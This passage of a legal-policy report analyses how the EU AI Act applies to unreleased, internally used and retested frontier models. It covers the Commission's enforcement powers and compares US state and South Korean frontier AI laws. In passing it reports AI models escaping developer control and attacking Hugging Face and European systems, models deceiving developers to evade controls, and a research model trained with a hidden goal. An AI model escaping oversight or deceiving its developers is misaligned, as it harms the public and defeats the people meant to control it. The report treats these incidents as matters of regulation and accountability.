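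The use must also have a sufficient connection with the EU. A company whose servers and staff are all in California has probably not supplied a model for use in the Union. Pistillo suggests that sending a system's output to European colleagues could be enough, but he relies on Article 2(1)(c), which refers to systems and not to models.

### Three cases

The table applies these readings to three kinds of model, each powerful enough to carry systemic risk.

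| Reading | Unreleased model, used only for research | Unreleased model that writes product code | Released model, retested with its safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing is exempt | Outside the Act | Outside, because it is not on the market | Inside, unless the test copy counts as a separate model |
| The Commission official's view | Outside until it escapes and affects the EU market | Uncertain, since the remark was about tests | Inside |
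| Failure of risk assessment | Inside only if the duties cover development before release | The same | Inside |
| Pistillo | Outside before deployment, or if the research is purely scientific | Inside if the company uses it in the EU | Inside |

A laboratory might train a research model with a hidden goal, ask colleagues to find the goal, and then delete the model. There is no strong argument for applying the Act as long as the experiment stays contained. If researchers instead test a future product while the company decides whether to release it, Article 2(6) no longer exempts the model, because the company did not build it only for science. Article 2(8) still exempts the testing.

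OpenAI's unnamed model seems to have been at this stage. Pistillo's theory would not bring it under the Act either, unless OpenAI's employees were already using it for ordinary work in the EU. To hold OpenAI responsible for it, the Commission therefore needs one of its own arguments, that the escape ended the exemption or that Article 55 covers development.

In the hypothetical case of the coding model, 200 engineers, some of them in Dublin, use an unreleased model to write the software for the company's chatbot. The company has finished its initial tests and relies on the model every day, so it would be hard to call this research. The company could more plausibly argue that the model is not on the market and is not essential to the product, because the engineers could write the same code by hand. The claim that the model is not essential becomes harder to defend as the model writes a larger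 share of the code. The public also has a stronger interest in this case than the phrase "internal use" suggests, because a security flaw that the model puts into the chatbot can harm customers who have never had access to the model.

The retested model is the easiest case for the Commission. If the safeguards are filters around the model, removing them from a copy leaves the model itself unchanged. If the developer has trained the copy to stop refusing requests, the guidelines still treat it as the same model, because a developer's further training belongs to the same life cycle. Both points weaken the argument a developer might make that the copy is a different model because no customer could ever use it. The Code also requires testers to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it would be strange if a test that a company runs to meet its duties under the Act for a released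 model fell outside the Act.

That would not by itself make OpenAI liable. A company can assess a risk properly, build a sensible test environment and still suffer a breach because of a flaw nobody knew about. The Commission would have to show that the assessment or the precautions were inadequate given what OpenAI knew, or should have known, at the time.

### What a court would have to decide

If the Commission finds a breach and the company challenges the decision, the EU courts could settle some of this. How much they settle will depend on which model the Commission's case is about.

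A court could decide a case about Sol on narrow grounds. It would have to decide whether the copy under test was the model on the market, and whether Article 55 requires a provider to control the risks of its own tests. In a case about OpenAI's unnamed model or Anthropic's internal one, the court would also have to decide whether Article 2(8)'s protection ends when a model escapes, and whether a provider can breach Article 55 before releasing the model. If it accepted the official's view, it would have to say how large an effect on the EU market is enough.

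Timing may complicate all these cases, because the Commission could not yet impose fines when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A company would surely object to a fine for a failure that ended before the Commission had that power, so the Commission may look for shortcomings that continued afterward.

Internal use would probably need a separate case, in which the court would have to decide how much weight to give Recital 97, what makes an internal process essential to a product, and what counts as use in the Union. EU courts consider a law's context and purpose as well as its words, which should help the Commission. But a fine needs a clear legal basis, and a company can point out that even specialists disagree about what these provisions mean.

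As of 4 December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published any newer guidance on the question. A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The official's remark in October is therefore the Commission's clearest public position on escaped models, and the 2025 guidelines remain its fullest statement on life cycles and internal use. The Commission could revise those guidelines before any court rules, but they do not bind the courts. An amendment to the Act would give developers more certainty. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that California's lawmakers have already addressed internal use in legislation. Their law expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

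## How the Commission can enforce the rules, and what it has done so far

In May 2026, the European Commission was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic over access to their latest models. Sharecast News (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding flaws in software, but that talks about Anthropic's Mythos were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings. At the time, the Commission could not require either company to give it access. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models, require changes, restrict sales in the EU and impose fines.

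Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act set out most of the Commission's enforcement powers, and Article 101 covers fines. The Commission will normally start with the mildest power, although only some powers require an earlier step.

### Alerts and requests for information

The Scientific Panel can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, the Panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the members, which means 31 of the current 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

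The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Most members are academics. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

Others can raise concerns too. A national authority that needs help with its own work may ask the Commission to use its powers, for instance when the authority cannot finish investigating a recruitment tool without information about the underlying model. Companies that build on a model can submit complaints, and staff of AI companies can report concerns confidentially through a whistleblower tool. Members of the public have no direct way to complain about a model. The complaint tool that the Commission opened for them in summer 2026 covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

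The Commission's first formal step is normally a request for information. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the request. A provider can answer through its lawyers, but it remains responsible for what they write. It can also request an extension before the deadline expires, if it gives reasons.

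### Evaluation with access to the model

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model classified as having systemic risk to investigate those risks, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page does not list insufficient answers as a condition for doing so. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before either evaluation.

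Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more detailed and lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider may not slow or limit access so much that it spoils the evaluation.

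The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

The provider has some protection. The Commission must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline in a formal decision. It may appoint outside experts to run the tests, but they must keep business secrets confidential. The provider can submit written objections to an expert's independence, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate recruitment, because people who can test frontier models often learned to do so while working for the developers. But the rule does not automatically exclude them, and the Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel without a call for applications.

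The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission therefore had the power to evaluate models for eight days before it had detailed rules for using that power.

### Required changes, restriction and withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take steps to comply with its duties. It can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. Its most drastic option is to request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

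A restriction might let only vetted customers use a model's hacking functions. A withdrawal would stop further supply, and a recall would take the model away from people who already have it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do all three quickly, but a recall can achieve very little once other people have downloaded the weights.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider act, but a provider that refuses risks a fine. The article does not let officials switch off a model themselves. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding by decision. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the closed case.

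Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, the provider has at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. Such an order can keep a model off the market. A company that received one would probably question its legal basis. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings, and a temporary ban goes well beyond that. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows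 it to seek a restriction, so the regulation only provides a faster procedure.

### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining a provider: infringing the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information or answering it wrongly, refusing a measure under Article 93, and denying access for an evaluation. In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

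The maximum is the higher of two amounts:

maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

T is the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The maximum fine is €15 million if T is €500 million or less, and 3% of T if it is more.

| Turnover in the preceding year | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
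| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The cap is therefore highest, relative to revenue, for small companies, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. For a large company, 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4%, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows up to 6%. Losing access to the EU market would soon cost a large developer more than the maximum fine.

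The formula also favours fast-growing companies because it uses the previous year's turnover. If a developer's turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year, the maximum fine in the second year is €150 million, or 0.75% of that year's turnover.

Article 101 also leaves some doubt about whose turnover counts. OpenAI lists an Irish subsidiary as the provider of GPT-6 Astra, and a company in that position might argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. The Commission would presumably use the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases.

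Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the Commission's evidence unredacted, so a company cannot use the case to study a competitor's secrets. All of this access begins only after the provider receives the preliminary findings.

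A provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### Wider powers over systems since July 2026

The amending regulation of July 2026 barely changed these powers over models. Its main effect on the AI Office was to expand the Office's role in supervising AI systems.

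The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, as further centralising enforcement. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

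If a frontier developer sells a tutoring chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot. If an unrelated start-up builds a similar chatbot on the same model, the AI Office still supervises the model, but a national authority supervises the chatbot.

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes exceptions for AI in regulated products, some high-risk uses, and systems used in law enforcement, border management, finance and the courts. National authorities supervise those systems, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

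For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, accept binding commitments, and impose fines and periodic penalty payments that add up until the company complies. While governments were still negotiating the text, Agence Europe compared the inspection powers to those in competition law, with access to premises, documents, employees and data.

As Mondaq describes the law, the Commission's powers to interview staff and inspect premises come from the rules on AI systems, not those on models. Fortune (2026) did not make this distinction when it wrote that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand a model provider's documents and test its model, but do not mention visits to its offices. So the AI Office could inspect OpenAI's premises to check whether ChatGPT tells users that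 they are talking to a machine, but would have to rely on written questions and technical access to find out how OpenAI assessed the risks of the underlying model.

The amendment also introduced two types of request for information about systems. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but can be fined if it answers with false information. It must answer a request made by formal decision. Article 91, which covers models, does not make this distinction.

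| Type of request | No answer | False or misleading answer | Incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a model provider, under Article 91 | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| About a system, simple | No fine | Fine | Not listed as a ground |
| About a system, by decision | Breach of a duty to answer | Fine | Fine |

For model providers, the maximum set by Article 101 applies to all three.

The AI Office caused some confusion by giving its first letters to model providers the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports the title in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reports that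 the Commission can fine a refusal on its own, without proving any other breach. A company that ignored its letter would therefore have a weak case if it argued that a simple request needs no reply, or pointed out that Article 91 requires the letter to warn about fines for wrong or incomplete answers but not about fines for silence.

### The record since August 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. The mistake may come from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which appeared on the weekend of 29 August.

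One set of requests, sent to leading developers, covered the safety and security of their models, their use of independent external evaluators and their monitoring after release. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports. The other set covered copyright and the public summaries of training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

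On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). AFP and Borak give that figure for all the requests, but Mondaq gives it only for those about training summaries, so the total is uncertain.

On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. The experts discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of models, how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI). At about the same time, the news agency AWP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests.

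The AI Office sent those two companies further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists about them in Lisbon a few days later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response, Uuk adds.

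The events of October are less clear. Bloomberg reported that the Commission contacted both companies that month about the incidents. Virkkunen described only the general requests, which were already public, and the specific questions of 6 November. Either the Commission sent another letter in October, or some reports dated the request to when the recipients' names became public. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company and gives 24 November as the date the Commission received the replies, but no larger outlet seems to have confirmed that date.

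According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or delay the decision until January. The Commission confirmed only the requests for information. As of 4 December, it had not announced any formal proceedings, evaluation, restriction or fine under the rules for models.

Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, not that it had found a breach. Officials could still use their other powers, and if they found no grounds for a penalty, the Commission would have to close the case with a formal decision.

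### Staff and expertise

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen gave these figures to the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July, Fortune reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

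The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the safety unit alone. Even if all 38 recruits joined that unit, it would have only about 80. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

These targets come from people who want stricter supervision, but they are plausible given the workload. If the safety chapter applies to 15 providers, the most its drafters expected, a unit of 40 has fewer than three people for each provider. Those people have to read long reports on several models a year, follow up incidents and, if the Commission orders an evaluation, design tests that are harder than the developer's own.

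Outside experts add to the expertise of the AI Office's own staff. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, whose tasks include model testing. It can also draw on the Scientific Panel and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. However, advisers with other jobs are a poor substitute for staff who follow the same company every week.

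More staff would not entirely solve the Commission's lack of information about incidents. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She suggested that companies sometimes do not know what their own AI agents are doing.

This does not necessarily contradict earlier reports, such as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed EU officials of their incidents. Virkkunen was also talking about other companies, and did not say which cases she had read about in the news. But her admission shows a weakness in written requests. The threat of a fine discourages a company from lying about an incident it knows of, but does much less to uncover one that nobody at the company has noticed,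 because the Commission can punish an incomplete answer only if the company was at least negligent.

Officials could evaluate a model to learn what it can do, but to find out what its agents did during a test three months earlier, they may need the company's logs and someone who can search them. The Commission can demand the logs as "additional information" under Article 91, but a unit of 40 people would struggle to repeat a search like Anthropic's, which covered more than 140,000 test runs.

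### Whether the Commission is moving too slowly

In their November 2026 letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and two other civil society groups called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal of models from the market. They argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous abilities to attack computer systems, and that AI had already attacked European IT systems after developers lost control of it.

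The Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which are informal discussions with providers about how they assess and reduce risk. Its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The AI Office planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after August, and to use its formal powers when the dialogues were not enough. It also noted that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the first actions are always requests for information, but that investigations are also possible.

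The Commission has good reasons for this approach. Officials can learn more from engineers who speak freely than from answers that lawyers have checked. The Commission also has a legal reason to ask questions first, because it can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. And if it lost its first major case through poor preparation, other companies would take later requests less seriously.

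The training summaries are the best evidence against relying on dialogue. The AI Office had been in contact with providers for almost a year, but large developers published their summaries only shortly before the Commission could impose fines. The prospect of fines seems to have prompted them to publish when discussion had not, although some companies may simply have been working towards that date.

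The legal reason for asking first does not apply when the AI Office investigates the systemic risks of a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office could have consulted the AI Board in August and sought access to Sol straight away. It chose to send questions first, which was defensible while officials were still finding out what had happened. That choice is harder to defend now that the replies have arrived, especially if they show that the companies cannot fully account for their own incidents.

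## Frontier AI laws outside the EU, and how they fit with the Act

The AI Act is no longer the only binding law on frontier AI. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's begins in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages until 2028. South Korea imposes a safety duty for very large models as part of a broader AI law. The three American laws share most of their wording, so a company that has prepared for one is nearly ready for the others. They have much less in common with the AI Act.

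### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model seems to fall outside the law unless it has used, or intends to use, that much computation itself. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

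The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

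A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles these risks. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. A system card, the technical description that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as this report.

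A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, which makes its promises enforceable in a way that the AI Act does not. But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It therefore faces less legal risk if it promises little, although it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

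California's lawmakers avoided the European dispute over internal use by treating a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it ever sells the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

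Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers. A start-up with $200 million of revenue that trains a model above the threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not face this penalty if it fails to. Separate provisions protect employees who work on these risks and report dangers to the authorities.

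On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws that prepare for outside audits but do not require them. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems and models. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organization. If someone sues over harm from a model, a past audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

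The other law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, MLex (2026) reported. A July 2025 version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee covered only audits required by state statute. If the final text kept that limit, the register will have little effect until California requires AI audits by statute. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and expects more rules to follow.

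### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She had already agreed with legislators to amend it substantially, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk and reportable incident as California's law.

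California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A court may see no difference, but a cautious company will write the more detailed version.

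The states differ more in how they supervise developers. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York also requires every large developer to file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contact persons, and to pay a share of the cost of supervision. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, although the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. For more serious violations, the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

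A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise the developers and can make rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York's rules could come to differ from California's without a new statute. The final RAISE Act contains no audit requirement and no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

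Illinois added an independent audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework and pay an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

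Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents Illinois's audit requirement as a move beyond laws that rely on documents written by the developer, including parts of the AI Act. That is right for the other two states, but the comparison with Europe needs more care because the EU's Code of Practice already has independent evaluators test the models. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. A company can therefore pass the audit by carefully following a weak framework, even if nobody outside the company has tested its model.

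### South Korea, China and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it covers many subjects, including labels for AI-generated content and duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and hiring. One article covers very large models. Under the implementing decree, it applies to models above 10^26 FLOP that also meet conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. Companies with such models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

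Foreign companies above a certain size need a local representative, as they do in the EU. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A corrective order from the ministry would matter more to a frontier developer than a fine.

China regulates mainly the services that companies offer to the public. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI have had to control illegal content, and those whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules have no threshold for computing power. The 2023 measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover models that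 developers use only internally.

The British government had not introduced a frontier AI bill as of September 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but developers give it access voluntarily.

### The laws side by side

The table leaves out China and the UK. It also leaves out SB 813 and AB 1405, which place no audit duty on developers. The EU column covers models with systemic risk.

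| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement 2027; framework and audit 2028 | January 2026 |
| Who has the main safety duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Companies with very large AI systems |
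| Compute threshold | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | 10^26, plus other conditions |
| Revenue threshold | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None for the safety duty |
| Duty to publish | Training summary; under the Code, safety summaries where necessary | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | The same, plus redacted audit report | None for the safety results |
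| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No fixed number of days |
| External audit | Independent model tests under the Code, with exceptions | None required | None required | Every year | None required |
| Internal use | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not expressly covered |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won |

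All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The AI Act covers more models and companies than the three state laws do. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP falls under none of the state laws, but it falls under all of the Act's safety duties unless its provider rebuts the presumption. This gap may not last, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law.

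Penalties differ even more. The AI Act allows a fine of up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and California would have to prove hundreds of violations to reach that amount. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale, whereas California's statute relies on penalties. But the state laws make more information public. Anyone can read a developer's framework and compare it with what the company does, while the EU's most detailed documents go only to the AI Office.

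The states also define incidents more narrowly than the EU does. In all three, a theft of model weights or a loss of control is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The California Legislature evidently chose this limit for reporting, because its definition for the whistleblower rules also includes thefts of weights that damage property. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk.

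OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch considered the attack reportable under the AI Act. California would have been the natural place to report it, since OpenAI has its headquarters there. But because nobody was hurt, OpenAI could argue that California law didn't require a report, unless the models had also deceived the company in the way the law describes.

### One breach under several laws

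Suppose a developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, has revenue of $20 billion and sells a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, it learns that intruders have copied the model's weights, along with conversations from customers in the EU, California and New York. Nobody has been hurt.

The Code requires the company to report the theft to the AI Office within five days, by Saturday, 6 March. Neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires a report, because the theft has caused no death or injury. The stolen conversations may trigger separate duties under personal data laws, such as the EU's requirement to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours.

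At 9 a.m. on Monday, 8 March, the company learns that the thieves have used the model to disable hospital computers in Lyon, Sacramento and Albany, and that patients have died as a result in all three cities. The frontier AI laws of California and New York now apply.

| Deadline | Report to | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | AI Office, about the theft | Code of Practice |
| 9 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority, if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent | California and New York |
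| 11 March, 9 a.m. | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
| 18 March | AI Office, about the deaths | Code of Practice |
| 23 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

Illinois's statute sets no later start date for incident reports, so the company probably also has to report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General by 11 March. If the same events had happened in November 2026, the RAISE Act would not yet have applied, and California's would have been the only state frontier law to report under.

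A company can use the same document to report an event to California and New York. Both states require the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Their definitions match, so the legal reasons can be the same too. The company must still submit the document separately in each state. In practice it will finish the document by New York's deadline and send California a copy then, twelve days before California's deadline. A single call to the police or the FBI may also satisfy the 24-hour rule in both states.

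The report to the AI Office has to be a different document because it needs more detail and the Code requires follow-up reports, whereas the states allow the company to amend its report if it learns more but don't require it to. The company could send the long European version to everyone, but few lawyers would recommend giving three more authorities a preliminary account that might turn out to be wrong. The report of 6 March is also unsuitable for the states, because it describes a theft that was not yet a reportable incident there.

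### What each law accepts from the others

The state laws accept compliance with another regime only if it is federal. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for incident reports are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them becomes a violation of the state law. New York has a similar clause but still requires a copy of each report.

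Illinois's clause goes further, allowing federal rules to replace the whole state law if they also require independent audits that are as strict as the state's own, or nearly as strict. Companies could then follow one set of national rules even if Congress never overrode the states. None of the three clauses has any effect until the federal government issues rules that qualify.

None of them accepts compliance with the AI Act as compliance with its own requirements. A separate Illinois bill of February 2026 would have treated a developer with a similar safety protocol as meeting one of the bill's main duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The law that Pritzker signed contains no such clause.

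Complying with American law does not count as complying with the AI Act. The Act lets the EU recognise foreign testing bodies by international agreement, but only under the rules for high-risk systems. A developer can show the AI Office its Californian framework as evidence of how it manages risk, but the Office can find it insufficient.

SB 813 has a more open recognition clause. It requires California's agency to avoid duplicate work, as far as practicable, by accepting audits and assessments that a company or auditor prepared for similar requirements. The clause does not exclude foreign audits or assessments, so the agency could in principle accept an evaluation done for the EU's Code. But since nobody has to use California's verification organisations, this saves companies little work so far.

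Even without formal recognition, a developer can write one safety framework instead of four, because the subjects overlap heavily and a single document can follow the strictest rule on each. It would need to cover the Code's four compulsory risks, because the states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out large-scale manipulation. It would also need the section on internal use that the states require and the level of detail that New York requires. The company would give the AI Office the full text and publish a version without trade secrets or security details, explaining in general terms what it had removed.

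The legal effect of each sentence in the framework would still depend on where someone enforced it. For example, if a company promises that outside experts will test every new model for cyber risks and then skips one test, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty for the broken promise itself, but the Commission must show a breach of Article 55. A company's lawyers may therefore want to put promises made only for the EU into a separate, unpublished annex. That would be a loss, because the public would see only the commitments that American law requires.

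The Illinois audit and the Code's external evaluation are harder to combine, because the audit reviews a company's compliance over a year and the evaluation is a technical test of a particular model. The same firm might have staff who can do both, but it would have to do them separately.

### The federal attempt to override the states

Most of the companies under these laws are American, so the federal government could change their legal position more than any state can. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which is called pre-emption. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

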